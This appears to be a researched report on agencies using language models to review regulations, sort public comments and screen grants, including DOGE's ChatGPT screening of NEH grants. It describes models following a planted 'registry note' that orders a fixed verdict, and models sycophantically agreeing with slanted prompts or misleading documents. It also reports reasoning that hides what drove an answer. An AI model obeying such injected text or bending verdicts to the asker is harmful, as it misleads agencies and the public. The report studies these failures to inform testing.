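Reported totals can also be far too high. Journalists wrote that the grants proposal had received 500,000 comments, but Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the real number was just over 164,000. The government's comment website let anyone who attached a file state how many people the file represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, its count rose from 310 to over a million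 by the next day. The GSA, which runs the site, removed the question in September 2026.

Reading 164,000 comments at two minutes each would take one person nearly three years. Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments as federal officials, say only a few comments in such large sets contain substantive information. An employee reading the two-hundredth letter of the day could easily miss one of them. Simple software can remove identical form letters, and an LLM can also group letters that make the same point in different words.

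The models cost little to run. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting short texts, and several of the best could classify 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. The author checked the final labels, but the test included only texts on which three leading models had already agreed, which excluded many of the ambiguous texts an agency would most need help with.

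### Position and argument

A test on real comments produced a more mixed result. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs to identify the commenter's position and main argument in each of 1,260 comments on an Agriculture Department proposal about the foods that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The researchers checked the answers against 150 comments they had labelled themselves.

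All four models were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracy between 91% and 96%. They were much worse at sorting the arguments. When the researchers gave them 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same proposal, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right one 70% of the time, and the worst, Mistral Medium, did so 41% of the time. When the models could name the arguments themselves, all four put a comment in the same group only 1.4% of the time.

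That last figure makes the models look worse than they were. A convenience store worker complained that a fixed minimum stock would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden", Gemini labelled it "inventory waste", and the other two chose "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable.

In a smaller exercise with 40 comments, chosen to include many on which the models disagreed, a human annotator also changed 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions. Nine of the new labels expressed ideas that no model had suggested in the first round. The exercise involved one person and one proposal, so it doesn't show how often people would disagree with each other.

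The choice of label still affects what officials see. If the summary mentions only a burden on small shops, the agency might respond by exempting them. The label "inventory waste" suggests a different solution, such as allowing more tinned or frozen food, which would also help large shops.

The models were best at identifying commenters' positions, which matters least in an ordinary rulemaking because the agency has to answer arguments rather than follow the majority. OPM, for example, went ahead with a rule although 95% of the comments opposed it. Positions matter more with a direct final rule, which a significant objection can stop, but someone still has to judge whether an objection is significant.

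Accuracy per comment is also a poor measure of whether a tool finds the arguments an agency needs to answer. Suppose 1,000 people write that repealing the heater rule will cause fires, and one engineer points out that a separate law requires the switch in nursing homes. A tool that misfiles 30% of comments at random will still group about 700 of the fire warnings correctly, so the agency will see that argument. The engineer's comment has a 30% chance of being misfiled, and a summary would then probably leave it out. Najera and colleagues did not measure how many distinct arguments the models missed.

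Ascher suggests that an agency could test a tool by running it on the comments from a past rulemaking and comparing its summary with the analysis that staff wrote at the time. For a new proposal, the agency could check whether the summary includes a sample of comments that staff had independently judged significant. He recommends against using an LLM if checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work from scratch, and he is not sure that checking a comment analysis takes less.

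### One system at every stage

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes SweetREX as an "all-in-one" tool that could choose which regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. That would save agencies from moving text between programs, but it would also allow an early mistake to pass through every later stage.

For example, if the heater rule's list of authorities omits the nursing home law, SweetREX will find that no statute requires the rule and give this as a reason for repeal in the draft proposal. The engineer's comment should expose the mistake, but a program that checks it against the same incomplete list may summarise the comment as a misunderstanding. Staff who read only the summary would have no reason to look up the law.

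Automating several checks with one AI system could let many more mistakes through. Suppose a tool wrongly marks 100 rules, and each of three later checks would catch 60% of the mistakes on its own. If the checks are independent, 40 mistakes survive the first, 16 the second and about 6 the third. If all three checks miss the same mistakes, 40 survive. The real figures are unknown, but agencies that automate all three with one system should expect a result closer to 40 than to 6.

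Human rulemaking has never been fully independent either. The office that wants a repeal often writes the proposal and answers the objections to it, and may not want to hear that it is wrong. Ascher similarly says that none of the risks of using LLMs is entirely new, because senior officials have always relied on fallible subordinates. But the people involved usually know different things. A programme officer may remember why a rule exists, and a lawyer who joins the project late may question something everyone else thought was settled.

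DOGE's slides left every decision to HUD staff, so they could still interrupt the automated process. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, though enthusiastic about AI review, questioned whether agencies would leave decisions to staff in practice. The slides are also ambiguous about what staff were supposed to decide. One says that teams select "the substantive arguments", which is a normal part of the job. Another tells staff to select the arguments "you believe should be in the Final Rule", which could be read as permission to leave out a strong objection because they disagree with it.

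Officials could also use the software to filter out comments on purpose. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, warned at the July panel that they could tell it to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He based this on DOGE's use of ChatGPT to judge humanities grants and gave no example involving comments. Such an instruction might never become public if it were written in a prompt, though it would probably leak if it were given to a team of employees.

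AI could also make the stages more independent. For a few dollars, an agency could give a different model the original preamble, a wider search of the law and all the comments, but not the first tool's reasoning, and ask it for the best case for keeping the rule. Ascher recommends asking LLMs for serious counterarguments before they reach a conclusion. Two models may still miss the same things if they learned from similar text, so staff would need to look up the laws and studies the second model cites. In the heater case, a lawyer would need a few minutes to check a citation to the nursing home law.

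## Experiments on how language models read statutes and respond to slanted instructions

The agencies that used AI to review their rules have not published tests of whether a small change in the prompt would have changed the AI's verdicts. Researchers have run such tests on other material, mostly contracts, court cases and moral dilemmas. Their results suggest where a review of regulations could go wrong, though many come from models that were out of date by 2026.

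### Asking the same question in different words

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, asked large language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to treat the job as landscaping. US judges often rely on ordinary meaning, the sense a typical English speaker would give to a legal text. Newsom argued that models trained on huge amounts of everyday writing could help judges find it.

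In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested whether language models' answers to legal questions change with the wording. He had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times, then measured how the probabilities of two competing readings varied. He found the models "highly sensitive" to phrasing (quoted in Arbel and Hoffman, *Generative Gap Filling*, 2026). However, a probability can move from 60% to 90% without changing the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) also points out that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially. Part of the variation may therefore reflect real differences between the questions.

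Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, wording the question nine ways for each without changing the content. One version asked whether the customer was covered, another whether the customer was not covered, and another whether the model agreed with the statement that the customer was covered. A model reached the same conclusion on all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

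Some of the inconsistency came from confusing questions. One asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John is not covered, a double negative that most people would have to read slowly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most consistent model, with at least seven of its nine answers agreeing in 125 of the 138 scenarios. When the four most troublesome wordings were excluded, its remaining answers all agreed in 92 scenarios. In the other third, a fairly ordinary change of wording still changed the answer. An agency that runs one fixed prompt over a whole code won't see these disagreements.

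Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) repeatedly tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions, based on real cases, about which of two parties should win. All three models sometimes picked different parties for the same question, even on the setting that should make their answers most predictable.

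In one follow-up, a newer model was much less sensitive to wording. Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar insurance scenarios, with fewer wordings. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 was relatively robust with its reasoning mode on, which makes the model work through intermediate steps before answering. But reasoning doesn't help with every legal task. In a project on German employment contracts, Wardas (2026) reports in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* that reasoning models did worse at classifying legal text.

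### Agreement with human readers

A model can give consistent answers and still read a text differently from most people. The insurance scenarios came from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 Americans, so Purushothama and colleagues could compare the models' answers with the public's. GPT-4's answers to the plainest question predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, after the researchers used the survey to choose the best cut-off. Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority in 61%.

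In one scenario, a sculptor's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 still didn't match human readers well, so on this task reasoning seems to have made the answers steadier but not much more like people's.

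Other comparisons are more favorable to the models. Eric Martínez (2025) took questions from decided court cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, which he judged at least as good as the courts' own record. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate each of the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey on the meaning of terms such as "vehicle". The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones. The survey had been public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on its results, a concern that Kruse addresses.

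*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable. Their answers differed significantly on 19 questions, but by a wide margin on only four. The models' answers varied less than people's and leaned towards governments and corporations. These two leanings could conflict in a review of regulations. A leaning towards companies might lead a model to call a compliance cost excessive, while a leaning towards governments might lead it to accept the agency's reason for imposing that cost.

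The lack of variety is a problem for any agency that hopes to catch mistakes by asking several models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes how three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. On points the grading regulation didn't address, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's reading, so polling only the models would have made the regulation look clear.

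Agreement with laypeople is not quite the right test for a repeal, because since *Loper Bright* courts decide the best reading of a statute themselves, using legal materials that most people have never seen. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that earlier researchers had run on judges and students. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, as it had the students', but sympathy for a party did not. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Being unaffected by sympathy would be an advantage in deciding the narrow question of whether a statute requires a rule.

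### Questions about repealed and obsolete law

None of these experiments asked a model whether a statute requires a regulation or merely permits it. SweetREX's reviews depended on that distinction, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests it. STARA's good results on reports to Congress are somewhat encouraging, but a model can find a reporting duty in a single text, whereas this question requires tracing a regulation back to the law behind it.

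The closest published test, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another. In some pairs, one law repealed the other, explicitly or by implication. In others, it made the other obsolete or extended it. Each of the seven models answered the questions from memory, then with the two documents supplied, and then with misleading versions of the documents. These versions changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between the laws, without directly stating a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

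| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%. Three of these models scored lower on the misleading documents, so the alterations must have steered them to particular wrong answers. On questions about open repeal, Gemini's score fell from 98.8% to 7.1%.

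Molfetta and colleagues call this a form of sycophancy, directed at official-looking text instead of at a user. Although they had told the models that they could discount documents that seemed misleading, the label seems a little harsh, since a lawyer given a statute with a false date might believe it too. The researchers also found that larger models were more easily misled. Llama was misled least, but it also gained less from the correct documents than the other three models, so it may have relied less on documents in general.

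The 97.5% figure is encouraging for an agency because it means a cheap 2025 model, given the right two laws, could nearly always tell whether one had repealed the other, at least in multiple-choice form. But its accuracy depended on the documents, and a tool that fetches an outdated copy of a statute puts the model in much the same position as the misleading versions did. The experiment did not test missing documents, which are the likelier problem with a tool such as SweetREX that relied on incomplete lists of citations. A model that has only half of the relevant law may do better than one with a falsified text, or its answers may be just as confident and wrong.

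### Guessing a purpose from the text

A reviewer who has a regulation but not its preamble must infer what the regulation is for. Arbel and Hoffman tested a similar problem with contracts. They hid a negotiated term in real agreements and asked laypeople, experienced lawyers and LLMs to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and LLMs 88%.

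The hidden term in this design gives researchers a known answer to score results against, which addresses a long-standing complaint about such research. *Generative Misinterpretation* (The Laboratorium, 2025), by James Grimmelmann and two co-authors, argues that experiments with LLM interpretation are "brittle and arbitrary" and that legal meaning has no answer key.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still better than any of the human groups. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals, and the rest from the language of the particular contract.

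If regulations work the same way, a model would easily guess that the invented heater rule exists to prevent fires, but probably not that the five-second limit is based on scorching time. Models would have the most trouble with odd-looking provisions, which are also the ones a reviewer is most tempted to delete.

Federal preambles would be a good way to test whether a model can identify a rule's purpose from its text. A researcher could give a model a few hundred rules without their preambles, ask what problem each rule addresses, and compare the answers with the agencies' own explanations. The rules would have to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the preambles. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that their method may extend to statutes, but nobody seems to have tried it on regulations.

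*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested how well four LLMs could label the types of interpretive argument in rulings of Germany's constitutional court. They averaged between 70 and 79 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall. The models were usually best at identifying arguments from a provision's wording and worst at identifying arguments from its place in the wider legal system. SweetREX had similar trouble with the prune rule, whose importance depended on the sections around it. The scores are only a hint of how well models can make such arguments themselves, because labelling an argument is a different task.

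### What could push a verdict towards deletion

A leading question can change a model's answer. When Purushothama and colleagues asked Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, whether it agreed that a customer was covered, and then whether it agreed that the customer was *not* covered, the share of "covered" conclusions shifted by 46 percentage points. In the great majority of scenarios, the model agreed with the negative version. Confusion over the word "not" may explain part of the shift, but the result also fits a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Asking a model to confirm that a section of a regulation exceeds its statute may likewise lead it to agree.

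The arguments in a prompt also affect a model's answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to counterarguments. A good counterargument should change some answers, but whoever writes the prompt decides which side's arguments to include, and a long prompt about regulatory overreach is unlikely to include a defense of the regulation.

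Models may also have their own biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared LLMs with people on moral dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to an abstract titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than the people did. In a second study with 490 people, the models showed the same bias. All of them except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which the people did not, so rephrasing a question could reverse a model's advice about the same action.

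PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more everyday situations. If they carried over to regulations, their effect would depend on how an agency phrased its question.

| Question in the prompt | Effect of a lean towards "no" | Effect of a lean towards inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agency repeal this section? | Keep | Keep |
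| Does a statute require this section? | Delete, if the tool deletes what no statute requires | Unclear |
| This section is due for deletion. Should the agency save it? | Delete | Delete |

SweetREX answered the middle question, and a "no" led to deletion by default. A model with both biases would therefore have tended to favour deletion at HUD, but keeping rules at an agency that asked the first question.

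This is speculative, because reading a statute is a different task from resolving a moral dilemma. The lean towards "no" may also vary between models and versions, so an agency would need to check the one it uses. According to 404 Media, the paper suggests that companies introduce the lean when they adjust a trained model to behave well as a chatbot.

People asked to improve a design, an idea or a situation tend to add something and overlook what they could take away. *More is More* (2024) summarises that finding and reports a similar bias in language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. In the human experiments, people added more when told to "improve" a design than when told to "worsen" it.

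A model with that bias, asked in neutral terms how to fix a troublesome regulation, would tend to propose a new exemption or a clarifying sentence rather than a repeal. If it marks half of a code for deletion, its instructions are the more likely cause. Virginia's experience is consistent with this, since its tool usually suggested trimming guidance documents, not removing them. But the inference is weak, because a prompt that allows only "keep" or "delete" gives the model no way to add anything.

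### The flipped-default test

An agency could measure the effect of its instructions by running the same rules through two prompts. One would tell the model to delete a section unless it finds a good reason to keep it, and the other would tell it to keep the section unless it finds a good reason to delete it. Everything else, including the model, the statutes, the criteria and the order of the answer options, would stay the same. The agency would count how many verdicts change.

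Suppose it tries this on 1,000 sections and gets these invented results:

| | Keep default: model says delete | Keep default: model says keep |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Deletion default: model says delete** | 160 | 260 |
| **Deletion default: model says keep** | 20 | 560 |

The deletion default produces 420 deletions, and the keep default produces 180. Switching the default flips 280 verdicts, 260 of which change to match the new default.

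Some verdicts would flip even if the prompt stayed the same, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found when they repeated questions, so the agency should run each prompt at least twice. If repetition alone flips about 40 verdicts, 20 in each direction, the default accounts for roughly the other 240.

Reporting the share of verdicts on which the two prompts agree would be misleading, because some of that agreement would occur by chance. A tool that marked 90% of sections for deletion under both prompts would give the same verdict 82% of the time even if it chose the sections at random. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined about 541,000 judgments by 21 LLMs that researchers use to grade other models' work. They warn that, for the same reason, simple agreement exaggerates how well such models distinguish better work from worse.

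A model can be right to change its verdict between the two prompts. A default settles close cases, so if the heater rule's costs and benefits were about equal, the verdict should depend on which side has to make the argument. The test therefore needs some sections whose correct verdict lawyers already know. Under both prompts, the model should keep a section that a statute requires the agency to have and recommend repealing one about a programme that Congress has closed.

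The model should also answer the legal question separately from the verdict. Whether a statute requires a section can't depend on the default, so if that answer changes, the model was wrong under one of the prompts. If 200 of the flips in the example above involved close cases and the legal answers never changed, the tool would be reading the law consistently. The number of deletions would then mostly reflect a choice officials made when they wrote the prompt. They might defend that choice, but they could hardly present the total as the AI's finding.

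Nobody appears to have published such a test on regulations. The closest is the experiment with nine insurance questions, which varied how a question was phrased but not which answer the model should default to when the argument is weak. HUD could run the test without building anything, because it already has the prompts for SweetREX and the results for more than a thousand sections. Most of the work would be legal. At an hour per section, one lawyer would need five 40-hour weeks to establish the right answers for 200 sections.

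The result would help settle the argument over sycophancy at HUD. If reversing the default changed only a few verdicts, there would be much less reason to worry that DOGE's instructions determined what the model found. If it changed hundreds, HUD would have good reason to discard the original list.

### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

Reading the tool's written reasons may not reveal a slant, so an agency may still need to run the experiment. In the heater rule, a model with a deletion default could write that no law requires the five-second limit because the statute uses the word "may". With a keep default, it could write that the statute authorises safety standards and the limit carries out that purpose. Both explanations are true and well grounded in the text, but neither mentions the default, which is the only thing that changed.

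Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the law a model names affects its verdict. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal authority in the question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model must decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it names should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

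The researchers tested seven open models on human rights cases, US court cases and confidentiality agreements. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict much less often. On one pair of human rights articles, it did so in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model.

Some of the unchanged verdicts were correct, because the same facts can breach both articles or neither. In another part of the study, researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22% of the answers changed. This is a less serious failing than it may seem, because the surrounding text still described the case and a careful reader could have worked out the answer from it. The authority did have some influence, since rewording the question in the human rights cases while keeping the same article changed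 only 14% to 23% of verdicts.

Sadhu and colleagues usually tested only 30 cases per model, and the models had 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. They also told the models to cite an authority, which makes a correct citation less impressive. Their finding is consistent with earlier research they summarise, in which models settled on an answer before writing out their reasoning, or wrote reasoning that omitted the part of the prompt that had influenced their answer.

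The researchers also added a fake "registry note" to the facts of each case, telling the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five models complied in 73% to 96% of cases, though some of those verdicts would have been the same without the note. This matters for anyone who uses an LLM to sort public comments, because a commenter could hide a similar instruction in a letter about a proposed repeal. Newer models may be less likely to follow such instructions, but an agency should test its own tool with one before a commenter tries it.

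Written reasons are still useful because a reviewer can check them. If a model reports that Congress repealed a programme in 1996 and a lawyer confirms it, the finding is correct however the model reached it. But a relevant citation does not prove that the model weighed the statute, nor does a balanced paragraph prove that the prompt was balanced.

Agencies could use the method of Sadhu and colleagues to test whether the tool's verdicts depend on the statute's text. For a section that the tool classifies as statutorily required, staff could replace the statute in the prompt with an unrelated one and run the review again. If the tool still classifies the section as required, something other than the statute's text produced the verdict, even if the original explanation quoted the statute accurately.

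## What courts require of a repeal and the disputes over AI records

If a model misreads a statute and nobody at the agency notices, the last check on the repeal is usually a lawsuit. The judge will usually ask whether the agency had the power to repeal the rule, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons, but is unlikely to ask how accurate the software was. The judge has to answer these questions from the published repeal and the administrative record, the file of documents behind it.

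### The reasons a repeal needs

The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the US Transportation Department required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, and estimated that this would save about 12,000 lives a year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's safety agency repealed the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars, most of these belts could be detached, and the agency doubted that people would leave them attached.

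In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts wouldn't work. The Court applied the test it would use for a new rule, rejecting the carmakers' argument that courts should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate. Under that test, an agency must examine the relevant data, explain its choice and consider every important part of the problem. Four justices, dissenting in part, added that a change of administration is a reasonable ground for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits, but the agency still has to carry out that reappraisal.

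In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) concerned a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants from deportation and let them work. All had arrived as children. The Department of Homeland Security ended the programme because the attorney general had concluded that it was unlawful. The Supreme Court ruled against the department without deciding whether the programme was lawful. It held that even if the work permits were unlawful, the department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation and weighed how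 far people had built their lives around the programme. The Court also refused to consider the fuller reasons the department gave nine months later, so an agency that publishes a weak, AI-drafted explanation can't count on improving it once someone sues.

### A repeal with one reason

Suppose the product safety agency repeals the invented heater rule and gives only one reason, that no statute requires the rule. The reason is true, but it doesn't explain why the agency chose to repeal a rule it was free to keep.

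Under *State Farm*, the agency would have to address the 400 fires a year that it reported in 1990, and probably the cheaper seven-second switch. If it now believes that few fires would follow a repeal, *Fox* requires it to explain why its earlier findings no longer hold. It should also consider people who relied on the rule, such as a landlord who allows portable heaters because they switch themselves off. The agency could still find that every heater now has a sensor anyway, or that the switch costs more than the fires it prevents. A court would probably accept either finding as grounds for repeal if the evidence supported it.

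The agency might also argue that it prefers to leave optional safety standards to the market. *Fox* allows such preferences, but the agency would have to explain why this one makes sense for heaters. That would be difficult in a bulk repeal that uses the same sentence to explain the repeal of a thousand sections.

The law requires much less explanation for repealing rules that no longer have any effect. If Congress closed a programme in 1995, an agency can explain the repeal of the programme's application form in a sentence, because there are no alternatives to compare and nobody is relying on the form. An AI tool that finds such sections gives the agency a reason that will usually stand up in court. If the tool instead finds sections that no statute requires, the agency still has to write most of the explanation.

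### The memorandum on unlawful rules

In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, beginning with *Loper Bright*. Agencies must repeal "facially unlawful" rules without public notice and comment where the "good cause" exception allows it.

HHS had relied on the same exception to correct its broken citations. Agencies use it regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). A 1947 government manual gives an example of proper use, in which an accident investigation shows that an air safety rule must change immediately.

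Trump argues that keeping an unlawful rule in force is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling compels the repeal. These are two of the exception's three grounds. Under the memorandum, an agency that repeals a rule this way writes a brief statement of why the exception applies. An agency that had listed a rule as potentially unlawful and then decided not to repeal it had to send the White House a one-page summary explaining why. Keeping a rule could therefore take more writing than repealing it, as with SweetREX's spreadsheet.

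Eli Nachmany, a lawyer who litigates over regulation, defends the policy in *"Good Cause" to Deregulate*. Nachmany argues that the president has a constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully and can't do so while enforcing rules that Congress never authorised. Many rules are now vulnerable because they rest on readings of statutes that agencies expected courts to accept under *Chevron*. Nachmany also points out that the good-cause exception is much older than *Loper Bright*, and argues that the decision only helps agencies identify which rules qualify. Several courts have said that the public has no interest in letting unlawful agency action continue.

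Those statements come from disputes over emergency orders, in which a judge weighs how likely the action is to be unlawful. Under the memorandum, the agency makes that judgement alone. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) object, in a paper from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme titled *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, that *Loper Bright* governs how courts read statutes and does not require agencies to discard old rules. They accept that an agency may skip comment when a court has struck down the whole rule or Congress has vetoed it, since nothing is left to decide. But an agency that has changed its reading of a statute usually still has choices, such as whether to repeal only part of the rule, and comments help it decide.

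Both sides would repeal a rule that really is unlawful. They disagree about whether an agency that concludes a rule is unlawful can repeal it without public comment, which might show that the conclusion is wrong. The objection to skipping comment seems stronger, particularly if the conclusion came from software. If a model overlooks the nursing home law in the heater example and the agency declares the rule unlawful, an engineer who knows about the law will have no chance to mention it before the repeal takes effect.

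The memorandum doesn't cover a rule whose only fault is that no statute requires it. Such a rule is lawful, so the agency has to follow the ordinary procedure to repeal it. But someone could mislabel the rule as unlawful, and under the memorandum the public could then lose its chance to comment. HUD's reviewer guide had already blurred the distinction between rules that no statute requires and rules that are unlawful.

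### What the courts have said so far

No court has yet settled whether the memorandum's theory is sound, partly because agencies have hardly used it. In a paper updated in August 2026, Hart-Curran and Kranz found no agency that had skipped public comment on the basis of a new reading of its statute under *Loper Bright*.

Older decisions mostly go against the theory. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency needs notice and comment to repeal even a rule it had issued improperly. But in February 2026 the same court rejected a complaint that an agency had not properly explained a change of position, because the judges agreed with the agency's new reading of the law and thought the law left the agency no choice. Hart-Curran and Kranz call this a "no-harm-no-foul approach". That approach would not save a repeal of the heater rule, because the word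 "may" leaves the agency a choice.

Courts have also rejected some related shortcuts. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts held that agencies could not justify pausing wind energy permits just by citing the president's order. A court in Washington struck down most of a rule on immigration appeals that the Justice Department had issued without first taking public comment, partly because the department considered the rule merely procedural. The government has appealed.

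A court may dismiss even a well-argued challenge if the agency replaces the rule before the court decides. An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in July 2025 to delay pollution deadlines for steel plants, and environmental groups sued that month. In December, after the plants had benefited from the delay for five months, the EPA replaced the interim rule with a final one that answered the comments. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in July 2026, reasoning that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, the court "could provide no meaningful relief".

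Interim rules still bring in comments, which can expose a mistake. In the same month, the EPA postponed standards for coke ovens, calling the deadlines "infeasible". Within months it withdrew the delay, saying it no longer believed that plants faced significant immediate difficulties, though the president then exempted them. With a normal comment period, the EPA might have reached its later view before postponing the standards.

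Direct final rules also carry a legal risk. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled for several states that had challenged Biden-era standards for cookers, which the Energy Department had issued as a direct final rule. The department had used a special procedure in its own energy statute, so the ruling may not apply to ordinary repeals. But DOGE had planned for SweetREX to draft a direct final rule alongside every proposal, and opponents of a repeal issued that way could make the same complaint that the public had no say in advance.

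### The humanities grants that ChatGPT screened

The closest courts have come to testing the use of a chatbot to delete regulations is a case about grants. In early April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes how DOGE chose the grants.

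NEH staff had already rated grants made under President Biden for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no background in the humanities, then took grants that staff had marked "N/A" and looked for reasons to cancel them too. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

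ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities to change their building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, which it linked to DEI through the words "Jewish thought". A North Carolina museum lost a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning because better conditions for the collection would help give "diverse audiences" access to it (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). ChatGPT flagged two of the eleven grants that involved such equipment.

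Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants, or 91%. DOGE kept only 42, so it must have cancelled at least 64 of the 106 that ChatGPT had cleared. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the NEH, wrote at the time that DOGE also wanted to cut grants to reduce the deficit, so a more accurate chatbot might not have saved many of them.

McMahon suspected sycophancy, meaning that ChatGPT gave the answers Fox appeared to want. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The wording of the question could also have produced many of these answers. The words "at all" set a threshold as low as the one in HUD's reviewer guide, and nearly any humanities project relates to culture or identity in some way.

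McDonald didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he saw that some of the reasons made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and his colleague refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

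### How far the ruling reaches

McMahon left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided, so the decision doesn't establish that a judgement made by ChatGPT is arbitrary. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders suggesting that disputes over cancelled grants may be contract disputes, which belong in a specialised court that can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision. The law is still unsettled. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on other Biden-era grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

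The winning arguments would rarely help someone challenging a repeal. Cancelling a grant because of the book's subject affects the author's speech, but a heater rule has nothing to do with speech. DOGE made the NEH decisions itself, while the process at HUD required the department's managers and lawyers to approve each deletion. If they did approve each one, a challenger couldn't easily argue that DOGE had usurped HUD's power.

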